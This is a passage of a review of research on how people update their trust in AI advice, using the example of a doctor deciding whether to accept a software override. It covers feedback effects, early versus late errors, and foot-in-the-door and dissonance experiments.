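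In a later experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people completed 7,200 trials with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about images. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. People who delegated did not record an answer of their own, so the experiment measures reliance but cannot identify accepted overrides.

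To estimate each participant's S, the researchers asked beforehand what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Under the rule, these two answers differ by 1/(S + 1), so a gap of 9 points implies an S of about 10, and a gap of 33 points implies an S of 2. Participants' beliefs then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own answers implied.

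Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, since by their standard a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because how well a system does on one task is often some evidence of how well it will do on another. But in this experiment, the carry-over could lead someone impressed by the AI's answers about images to expect too much of it on grammar. A doctor could make the same mistake if software that reads X-rays well also advised her on drug doses.

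### Beliefs that do not move

People update at half the proper rate overall, but this appears to be because many reports don't change at all, rather than because everyone adjusts a little too cautiously. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their own data and found that 67.3% of the changes in belief were exactly zero. Among the reports that did change, the rate of updating was 0.95 of what the rule prescribes, compared with 0.49 across all reports.

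Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report may mean that the belief stayed the same, that it moved too little to bother reporting, or that the person was rounding or tired of answering. So we can't conclude that people learn correctly one time in three and otherwise learn nothing. The figure of 0.95 also leaves out every case in which the report didn't change, so it describes the data but isn't an estimate of how well people learn.

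Rounding alone could make a participant appear to learn only from failures, even if she follows the rule exactly. With p = 0.7 and S = 10, she should move to 72.7% after a success and 63.6% after a failure. If she answers in multiples of ten, she will still report 70% after the success but 60% after the failure.

Some participants probably did fail to learn. Those who never changed a report in 30 trials had seen results just as far from their expectations as everyone else. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for people who had changed at least one report. Reports changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task than later, which fits the rule's larger early steps. Reports changed about as often when people had let the AI answer (30%) as when they had answered themselves (33%). Participants saw the AI's result either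 way, and relying on the AI did not seem to make its result more persuasive.

### Types of trust dynamics

People also differ in how their trust develops. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) sorted participants into three types with a clustering algorithm, and *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same three in a different kind of task. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust in line with the system's performance, and their trust gradually stabilizes. "Disbelievers" have little trust throughout, and "oscillators" have trust that swings widely.

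Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested whether these types also appear when the system is less reliable. They had 130 people look for threats in drone photographs over 100 trials while steering a drifting circle on another screen. An automated detector, right 62% to 70% of the time, announced whether there was a threat. After each trial, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust. Chung and Yang classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators.

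Their model resembles the Beta-Bernoulli rule, except that successes and failures can have different weights for each person. For disbelievers, a failure weighed on average about 15 times as much as a success. For Bayesian decision makers, the two weights were similar, but their starting opinions were so firm that single outcomes hardly mattered. With that group's average values, one success would raise trust from 64.4% to 64.6%. Some people may have moved much more than these averages, but the averages give little reason to expect a large change after one good result.

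Disbelievers acted on the detector's announcement without checking the photographs in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers and 40% for oscillators. Pooling these types in one log would be enough to produce runs.

The labels are less reliable. A clustering algorithm will divide people into groups even if they vary smoothly. When Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to their participants' ten-trial sequences, a model with no updating fitted best for 36% of the sequences. But when they simulated sequences from known models, the procedure picked the no-update model correctly only 60% of the time, and did much worse for most of the others. A hospital would need far more than ten cases to tell what type of user a doctor was.

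### When reliance starts high

If doctors initially distrusted the software, a successful first override could greatly change how much they defer to it later. Jones and colleagues expected their participants to be wary of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, at first and to rely on it more as they saw it perform well. They ran four experiments to test how the model's past performance affected reliance.

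In each experiment, an adviser discussed four questions with the participant and then argued against the participant's answer to a fifth. "Helpful" advisers had argued for the right answer on all four earlier questions, "mixed" ones on two and "unhelpful" ones on none. The table shows how often participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
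|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | LLM | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | LLM | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | LLM | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | LLM | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question on which the participant was unsure. Acceptance was therefore high even for the unhelpful adviser, though the researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every acceptance was overreliance. With feedback, an adviser's good record made participants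 more likely to accept the bad advice, but without feedback the record made no clear difference.

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults received advice from either an LLM or another participant, always with feedback. A perfect record helped the LLM much more than it helped the human advisers. In first conversations, before the LLM had a record, participants who disagreed with it accepted its advice 83% of the time across the helpful and mixed versions. By the fifth question, the rate for the helpful LLM was 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the mixed LLM's advice fell. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it when they see errors.

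Acceptance that starts at 83% can rise by at most 17 points, so a first acceptance has little room to raise later reliance. But the comparison probably understates the gain, because true advice tended to persuade more people, and by design the advice was true in about three-quarters of the first conversations and only half of the fifth. When the researchers used the mixed LLM's first conversations as the starting point, acceptance rose from 74% to 90%. The evidence for a rise was weaker when they used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the advice was true.

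Reliance also starts low for some kinds of advice. In the third experiment, participants accepted only about 30% of the first one-line hints that contradicted them. A good record could have raised reliance well above that, but when the hints were helpful and participants received feedback, acceptance was 32% on the first question and 28% on the fourth. An LLM that gives arguments may be persuasive from the start, unlike a bare recommendation such as many hospital alerts.

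The groups without feedback also provide an indirect test for a carry-over effect, in which accepting one override makes people more likely to accept another. Wrong answers were harder to argue for, so people with the unhelpful LLM accepted fewer of its early overrides. In the second experiment, they accepted 53%, compared with 83% for people with the helpful LLM. A carry-over effect should have made the helpful LLM's group more willing to accept the last override, but the two groups accepted it at almost the same rate, 89% and 90%. These rates were so high that they could have hidden an effect. In the third experiment, where the final rates were lower, acceptance stayed at 48% in the unhelpful LLM's group and fell from 81% to 38% in the helpful LLM's group. The helpful LLM's group was therefore less willing to accept the last override, the opposite of what a carry-over effect would produce.

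Participants may have thought less of the LLM that kept making bad arguments, but this should have made a carry-over effect look larger. The comparison in the third experiment involved only 97 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also had just five short conversations and earned nothing for correct answers. Still, the comparison is some evidence against a strong tendency to accept again when people learn nothing about the outcome.

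The lack of feedback seems to have stopped people from learning even from their own disagreement with the LLM. Participants often rejected the unhelpful LLM's false claims, then trusted its last claim as much as if it had always been right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process; 2026) also tested AI recommendations without feedback and found no learning over time in its participants as a whole.

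### Seeing only how the AI's option turned out

Few experiments show how feedback affects reliance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which gave outcome feedback. Researchers who give feedback usually reveal the correct answer, so participants learn how both options would have done, as the rock-paper-scissors players did.

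A doctor who accepts an override usually sees only how the AI's plan turned out. Machine learning researchers call a similar problem "selective labels". As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, one of the possible decisions leaves the outcome unobserved. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

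Suppose that when a doctor and the AI disagree, the AI's plan succeeds 85% of the time and hers would have succeeded 90% of the time. She starts with p = 0.7 and S = 10, and counts the AI as right whenever its plan succeeds. After 20 accepted overrides with 17 successes, her belief in the AI has risen to 0.80. After 100 with 85 successes, it is 0.84. She has estimated the AI's success rate quite accurately, but for every hundred overrides she accepts, about five fewer treatments succeed than if she had followed her own plans.

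Most of the successes she credits to the AI would also have happened with her own plan. If the two plans succeed or fail independently of each other, both would work in 76.5 of every 100 cases, only the AI's in 8.5, and only hers in 13.5. When only one plan would work, it is therefore hers about 61% of the time. If she accepts the AI's plan in all 100 cases, she sees 85 successes and cannot distinguish the 8.5 in which her own plan would have failed from the rest.

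She could compare the AI's 85% with her own record, but she would need about 680 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Her usual success rate could also mislead her, because the cases in which the AI contradicts her may be harder than average. If she underestimates herself and thinks her own plans would succeed only 80% of the time, she may go on accepting indefinitely. She will estimate the AI's success rate more accurately with experience, but she will never correct her estimate of her own because she won't see how her plans would have turned out.

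In this way, a first acceptance can lead to unjustified deference even if the doctor has no irrational wish to be consistent. She mistakenly treats a good outcome as proof that the AI was right to contradict her. If that outcome would have been equally likely under her own plan, it should not change her opinion of whose plan was better.

### When an early refusal stops the learning

One-sided feedback can also make people refuse too often. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that people and organizations who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, which they called the hot stove effect. People discover that they have overestimated an option because they keep choosing it, but they avoid an option they underestimate and so never learn that it is better than they thought.

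Suppose a doctor new to the AI has p = 0.7 and S = 2, and accepts overrides only while she expects the AI to be right at least 60% of the time. She learns whether it was right only when she accepts, and it is actually right 85% of the time. If the first override she accepts turns out to be wrong, her belief drops to 0.467 and she stops accepting them. About 15 of every hundred such doctors will give up on the AI after a single case. With S = 10, a doctor's belief would drop only to 0.636 and she would keep accepting overrides, so a firmer starting opinion protects her from this mistake.

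Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a similar bias arises even if people only try an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. In his example, an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. An unlucky start therefore has more weight in the final average than a lucky one, because fewer later results dilute it. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative 58.7% of the time.

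Bayesian methods such as the Beta-Bernoulli rule do not fully solve the problem. Denrell showed that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average, but under common assumptions most learners still underestimate the option, and a minority with high estimates balances them out. If a hospital introduced new software, most doctors could therefore come to underrate it slightly, even if they all reasoned well.

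Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes people more likely to persist with poor options. The slow updating in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues might therefore keep people from abandoning a good AI after one failure, but also make them slower to abandon a bad one.

The hot stove effect depends on people not learning whether the AI was right when they refuse its advice, but sometimes they do learn. Participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues trusted the aid more after refusing its advice and finding out that it had been correct. In an emergency department, what a doctor learns depends largely on whether she sends the patient home. If she discharges him against the software's advice, she may learn within days that it was right. But she may never learn that a patient she admitted on its advice would have been fine at home,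 so excessive warnings can go uncorrected.

The situation is reversed when the software advises discharge. A doctor who refuses the advice and admits the patient may never learn that the software was right, so she can fall into the hot stove trap. If she accepts it, she is more likely to discover a mistake, provided the hospital tells her when patients come to harm. But serious harm may be rare. If one in 200 accepted discharges led to serious harm, she would have a 61% chance of accepting 100 of them without seeing any.

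## Whether early experiences outweigh later ones

Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a doctor ends up with the same opinion of the software whether its mistakes come first or last. If real doctors give extra weight to their first few cases, which psychologists call *primacy*, a first accepted override could influence them long after they have seen better evidence. Giving extra weight to the latest cases is called *recency*.

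Primacy would mean that she still thought less of the software at the end of a series of cases because the mistake had come first. A stronger reaction to an early mistake is not enough to show this, because under the rule a first outcome should move her more than a later one. But she should also recover quickly. With p = 0.7, three correct recommendations make up for one initial mistake, whatever the value of S.

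The rule assumes that the software's accuracy stays the same. After the vendor updates it, old cases are weaker evidence about the new version, so a sensible doctor would give recent cases more weight. A lasting effect of the first few cases is harder to justify, unless the doctor stopped using the software and had no newer cases to go on.

### One error, early or late

In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023) ran two experiments on how people use a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which contained an error either early or late in the series.

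In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators while an AI classified 14 images. In most groups, the AI raised one false alarm, mild or severe, on the first image, the last image or a random one. In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters had 197 people estimate the percentage of orange pixels in pictures, with an AI that gave faulty advice in 10% of trials, either early or late.

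| Experiment | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | – | Fell further and for longer after an early error, but timing made no clear difference when users had more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Fell after early and late errors, then recovered | Fell clearly only after an early error, then recovered |
| Freel and colleagues | Lowest after a severe late error | – |
| Mesters | Lower after a late error | No clear difference |

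Early errors seem to damage reliance more, while late errors seem to damage trust more. This may be partly because of when researchers asked about trust. Freel and colleagues asked only once, after the last image, so people who saw a late error rated their trust almost immediately afterwards. People who saw an early error had seen 13 correct classifications since then. One person in this early-error group wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

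The recency effect in that experiment is also less certain than it first appears. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.01 after a late error and 3.11 after an early one, and it fell to 2.72 when the late error was severe. But Freel and colleagues list clear differences only between a severe late error and either a mild error or no error, and only in the military role. They list no clear difference between a severe error on the last image and a severe error on the first, which is the comparison that would isolate timing.

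Ratings taken right after an error can exaggerate its effect. In a driving simulator, 31 people rode in an automated car and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale after each overtaking maneuver. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for one group and pulled over. That group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next maneuver. By the seventh maneuver it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group without a malfunction, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A first request to take back the wheel had a similarly brief effect, but trust continued to decline after a second request near the end of the drive.

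The reliance results of Kahr and colleagues roughly match what the Beta-Bernoulli rule predicts, which is a bigger drop after an early error and then a recovery. Kim and colleagues found something closer to primacy, because the drop after an early error persisted. But a fair test must compare the groups after both have seen the same number of errors. Until the late error happens, the early-error group has seen a worse record and should rely on the algorithm less. With S = 2, one error in ten cases should still leave a person's belief 8 points lower than ten successes would.

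Kim and colleagues also found that the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Early errors may therefore affect doctors less if medical software is designed to let them weigh its estimate against their own, rather than only accept or reject its recommendation.

### A good or bad first session

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions in a week. In each session, participants twice searched a list of 12 houses for the only one that met a set of requirements, and earned a small bonus for finding it. They could ask an automated system for a suggestion and check the suggested house's details before submitting it. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the eight groups covered every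 possible sequence of right and wrong sessions. Participants rated their trust after each session.

Among people who had only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). Among people who had two good sessions, the order made no clear difference. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential, but they compared trust averaged over all three sessions, so a good first session can raise all three ratings and a good last session only one. The next table shows how this affects average trust for a learner who follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule with p = 0.7 and S = 2, counting each session as one trial.

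| Order of sessions | Belief after first | After second | After third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Bad, bad, good | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Good, good, bad | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Bad, good, good | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

This learner has no bias toward early sessions, and with one good session she ends at 0.48 in either order. Her average, however, is much higher if the good session comes first. One good session at the start gives her a slightly higher average than two at the end. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no clear difference between the corresponding groups of participants and took this as further support for first impressions. The rule also predicts that order affects average trust just as much when there are two good sessions, but participants did not clearly show this. The trust ratings are therefore weak evidence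 of primacy.

Participants' behavior is more informative. Tolmeijer and colleagues report how many people in each group opened the system's suggestion and how many of those submitted it. These figures and the group sizes give the share of second-session searches in which people submitted the suggestion.

| Suggestion in the second session | After a good first session | After a bad first session |
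|---|---|---|
| Right | 46% | 34% |
| Wrong | 27% | 4% |

Two days after a good first session, people submitted a wrong house in 27% of searches, compared with 4% after a bad first session. This difference is too large to attribute to chance and is about twice the difference for correct suggestions. A good start therefore led to overreliance, though relying on the system may have been reasonable, because it had been right both times and checking a house took effort. Participants did not record their own choice before asking for help, so these submissions are not strictly accepted overrides.

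By the third session, most of this effect had disappeared. After two good sessions, people submitted a wrong suggestion in 8% of searches, compared with 4% after two bad ones. Participants may have become better at checking, since overall they found the right house in 92% of searches in the third session, up from 66% in the second.

Four of the groups had one good session and one bad one before the third session, so they provide the cleanest test of order. When the system was right in the third session, people submitted its suggestion in 48% of searches if the good session had come first and 42% if the bad one had. When it was wrong, they did so in 8% and 4% of searches, respectively. Both differences suggest that the first session had more influence than the second, but either could easily be due to chance.

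### When the AI improves

A longer bad start may be harder to overcome. In an online experiment, 98 people saw an automated aid's recommendation and then judged whether a briefly displayed image was mostly blue or mostly orange. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust in the improving aid declined, even though the aid was perfect by the end. Another 49 people used an aid that started at 70% accuracy, and their trust rose for four blocks and then leveled off.

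Participants may not have noticed the improvement, so this is not necessarily lasting damage from a bad first impression. They never learned the correct answers, and the images were split 51 to 49 between the two colors. In the first block, people whose aid was right 70% of the time trusted it less than people whose aid was no better than chance, so a better first impression cannot explain why the 70% group's trust later rose. The two original groups, which saw the same accuracy levels in opposite orders, did not clearly differ in average trust.

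Trust ratings were also a poor guide to behavior. As the aid improved from 50% to 100%, people's answers became more accurate, so they were probably still following many of its recommendations even as they rated their trust in it lower and lower. The experiment did not record what they would have answered without the aid, so it cannot show how often they deferred to it.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller measured that more directly. They had 87 people forecast a river's level ten times and revise each forecast after seeing advice. Half the participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and half thought a human expert gave it, but both groups saw the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine were good, and participants learned the true water level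 each time.

The researchers measured weight of advice, which is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Between the second and tenth forecasts, the change in this measure was 0.28 higher for the algorithm than for the expert, or 0.32 after adjusting for participants' prior expectations. A costly first error therefore did not stop people from later making more use of the algorithm than of the expert. But every participant saw that error, so the experiment cannot show whether their use of the advice recovered fully.

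### How long a first impression lasts

Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from people or algorithms. Participants used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. This difference grew quickly in the first days and then stabilized, roughly along a logarithmic curve. Chacon and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial.

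A person who gives every day equal weight also learns fastest at the beginning, so the shape of the curve does not show that early experiences outweigh later ones. Suppose someone with p = 0.7 and S = 2 gets one piece of advice a day from an algorithm that is right 40% of the time. On average, the first day lowers her belief by 10 points, and the last nine days lower it by about 2.5 in total. To detect primacy, researchers would have to give people the same good and bad advice in different orders.

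Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, in which the AI's performance changed. Across her studies, she found that certain early experiences could anchor people's behavior and lead them to rely on the AI too much or too little, but only temporarily. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI, which she warns may not always be appropriate.

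Familiarity does not seem to change reliance much when the AI's accuracy stays constant. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and trust rose when accuracy was high. A replication gave comparable results. People who trusted or relied on the AI more in earlier cases also did so more in later ones, but lasting differences between people could produce this correlation even if early experience had no effect.

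People can also form a first impression before the first case. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system's stated accuracy affected people's trust independently of its actual accuracy. In the formula, the stated accuracy sets p, and the doctor's confidence in it sets S. A doctor who firmly believes the vendor's figures will learn little from her first accepted override, whether it turns out well or badly.

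Warnings can work the same way. In a second driving experiment, some participants learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned again during the main drive, their average trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Average trust among participants without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. The warning did not noticeably reduce trust at the start of the drive. These groups had only 11 or 12 people each.

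### From early accuracy to early acceptance

Most of these experiments varied how accurate the AI was early on, and none controlled whether people accepted its first advice that contradicted them. The two are easy to confuse because accuracy affects acceptance. In the first house-hunting session, people submitted the system's suggestion in 35% of searches when it was right and 6% when it was wrong. Early accuracy therefore produced many more early acceptances, but it also gave people good reason to think the system worked.

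Either could have contributed to the overreliance two days later. Dividing the change in later acceptances by the change in earlier ones, as in the example with preselected answers, would wrongly attribute the effects of everything participants had learned about the system to the first acceptances.

The experiments can still suggest how large a lasting carry-over effect might be. A good start should increase later deference both through what people learn and through any carry-over from their acceptances. If the combined effect is small after a few sessions, neither part can be large by then, unless something else offsets it. The combined effect appeared small in the third house-hunting session, but the groups had only about 25 people each, so even a difference of 20 percentage points could have been missed. The combined effect was large in the second session, two days after the first, and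 a substantial carry-over effect could have been part of it.

When the AI made a late error in the 14 legal cases, participants had already seen a run of good advice and had probably accepted some of it. The error caused no clear drop in reliance. The first acceptance need not have had any special influence on this result, because one error should matter less after a long run of successes. Tolerating a late error could still be dangerous if an update had made the software worse, since a doctor who dismissed the first new mistake as an exception would be slow to notice the change.

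People in these experiments also recovered over closely spaced cases. Drivers regained trust after one more overtaking maneuver, and participants in the legal experiment recovered within 14 cases. A doctor might disagree with the software about a life-threatening decision only twice a year. If her first impression took five such cases to fade, it would influence her for more than two years.

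## Whether agreeing once makes people agree again

A doctor who accepts an override may never find out whether the software was right, but she knows that she gave way. Psychologists have several theories about why giving way once might be enough to make her do it again. If one of them is correct, a first acceptance could increase her later deference even when it teaches her nothing about the software, and better feedback would not fully prevent this.

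### Why people might repeat themselves

According to psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often have only weak attitudes and infer what they think from what they do. A doctor with no firm opinion of new software might notice that she followed its advice and conclude that she thinks well of it. She has less reason to conclude this if something else explains what she did, such as a protocol that required it. The effect should last, because her view of herself has changed. It should be weaker for decisions she cares about deeply, since she is more likely to have firm views on those already.

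She might also want to be consistent, or to look consistent to others. If her colleagues saw her follow the software on Monday, she may feel she owes them an explanation for ignoring it on Tuesday. This pressure should fade with time, or when she works with people who did not see the first decision.

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people find it uncomfortable to act against their own views and can relieve the discomfort by changing those views. A doctor who gave up her own plan might justify the choice by coming to think the AI's plan was better than it had seemed. Like self-perception, this should work best when she was free to refuse, because someone who had to comply has little to justify. But it should be stronger when the stakes are high, since she then has more to justify.

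### Small favors and large ones

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. These experiments are relevant to slippery-slope arguments because the second request is larger.

In *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them to answer a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the woman's home counting and classifying all the products she used.

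| First contact | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Agreed to a survey and answered the questions, if willing | 52.8% |
| Agreed to a survey but heard no questions, if willing | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organization and the survey, with no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

Only about two-thirds of the women in the first two groups agreed to the survey, but the percentages include those who refused, according to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*. The comparison is fair because the researchers did not compare only the agreeable women with everyone else. None of the women who refused the survey later agreed to the visit. If they would have refused the visit anyway, the survey raised agreement among the remaining women from about 33% to 79%.

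That effect is very large, but it may have required answering the survey questions as well as agreeing to. Women who only agreed to the survey were 11 points more likely to accept the visit than women with no earlier contact. With fewer than 40 women in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard. Of the people first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of the other three groups combined and below 20% of people with no earlier request.

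Self-perception can explain these results more easily than a feeling of obligation to the first requester, because a different person made the second request. People may have come to see themselves as supporters of good causes. If deference to AI worked the same way, accepting an override from one system could make a doctor more willing to accept one from another.

### The effect since 1966

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, report that no later study has matched the size of the original effect and that meta-analyses, which combine many studies, tend to find a small one. They repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, starting with a small request increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. Over the following decade, people in their samples became less willing to comply.

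Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and concluded that several processes operate at once, including self-perception, commitment, and reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom. Reactance works against the others, so a first request can backfire.

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, tested when agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The larger request came from either the same person or someone else, immediately or two days later. The small request increased compliance in three of these four situations but reduced it when the same person made the larger request immediately. A doctor whose judgment is contradicted several times by the same software during a shift is in a situation similar to that last one.

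Agreeing once may also make people feel that they have done enough. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door effect with "slacktivism", in which a small gesture of support replaces more demanding help. A doctor who has followed the software's recommendation once might likewise feel that she has shown she is open-minded and can trust her own judgment next time.

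It is also unclear whether self-perception causes the effect when it occurs. If it does, refusing should make people more likely to refuse again. *To comply or not comply* (Snyder and Cunningham, 1975) tested this by telephoning people and asking them to answer either eight questions, which almost anyone would agree to, or 50, which almost anyone would refuse. People who got the easy request were later more willing to answer 30 questions for a different organization. But Dolinski (2009) found a result that he considered a serious challenge to the self-perception explanation.

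Snyder and Cunningham's design comes close to assigning acceptance at random, because the size of the request largely determined each person's answer. The design would be harder to use with AI advice, because an absurd first recommendation would also lower people's opinion of the AI.

### When a machine makes the request

The effect does not seem to require a human requester. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people to a humanitarian organization's website. Visitors first asked to sign a petition were more likely to comply with a donation request than visitors who saw only the donation request.

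Lee and Liang tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a robot and found a strong effect. According to *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023), the effect did not depend on the robot's performance or on how credible people found it. This suggests that people complied again for some reason other than having learned that the robot was competent. If the same were true of AI advice, accepting an override could increase deference to a poor system as much as to a good one. The finding may not apply to AI advice, though, because people can do a robot a favor without thinking it is right about anything.

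Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the technique with an online banking chatbot. Participants asked it whether they could use their debit card in the United States. The chatbot then asked some of them for a rating of one to five stars, before asking everyone to fill out a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Participants who had given a rating were significantly more likely to agree to the questionnaire.

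However, the researchers followed earlier studies in removing people who declined to give a rating, 22 in this case. This biases the comparison, because people who won't give a star rating probably won't fill out a questionnaire either. The study had 179 participants before this step, so if the two groups were about equal, the researchers removed roughly a quarter of the group that received the smaller request.

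Suppose the rating had no effect and 60% of each group, or 54 out of 90 people, would have agreed to the questionnaire. If all 22 people who declined the rating would also have declined the questionnaire, removing them leaves 54 out of 68, or 79%. The chatbot would then appear to have raised compliance by 19 percentage points, even though it had influenced no one. Freedman and Fraser avoided this problem by also counting the women who refused the first request.

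### An extreme request from a robot

Büttner and colleagues tested the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which a person makes an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. People tend to see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return. If this worked for AI advice, a doctor who rejected an AI override to send a patient to intensive care might become more willing to accept a later one to keep him overnight.

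The researchers placed a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, where it asked passersby to help international students learn about German culture. It followed a script and used no AI. It asked 53 people to volunteer for two hours a week for two years and, if they refused, asked them to help at a single two-hour event instead. It asked another 49 people only about the single event.

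Surprisingly, 13 of the 53 agreed to volunteer for two years. Another nine agreed to the single event, so 41.5% accepted one of the two requests. In the group that heard only the smaller request, 51.0% accepted it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the gains of 18 to 33 points that human requesters achieved in earlier experiments. Those gains do not seem limited to the 1970s. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers describe almost the same results from 410 people on a German university campus 45 years later.

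Büttner and colleagues rejected the usual practice of excluding people who accepted the extreme request, because those people would probably have accepted the smaller request too. Excluding them would have meant comparing 22.5% with 51.0%, a large effect in the wrong direction.

People may therefore feel less need to return a robot's concession than a person's. That would be consistent with a strong foot-in-the-door effect for robots, because self-perception does not require people to feel obliged to the machine.

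### Whether people talk themselves into it

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the justification of past choices more rigorously, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories. The researchers told students that their university was considering an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. Two groups wrote arguments for it. The researchers reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse and instructed the other to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies.

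Dissonance theory predicts that students who were free to refuse to write about the policy should change their minds more than students who were instructed to, because they cannot say the researchers made them do it. They did feel freer, but average support for the policy rose by 1.00 point in the free group and 0.97 in the instructed group. It rose by 0.47 points among students who wrote about other policies. Freedom to refuse had a very large effect in the 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues adapted, but that experiment had only ten people in each group.

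Arguing against their own view changed students' attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations more than writing about something else, whether or not they felt free to refuse. It also made them more uncomfortable, as the theory predicts. But among students who felt free to refuse and wrote in favor of the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up supporting it less, so the study gives no evidence that they changed their minds to relieve discomfort. They may have found some of their own arguments persuasive.

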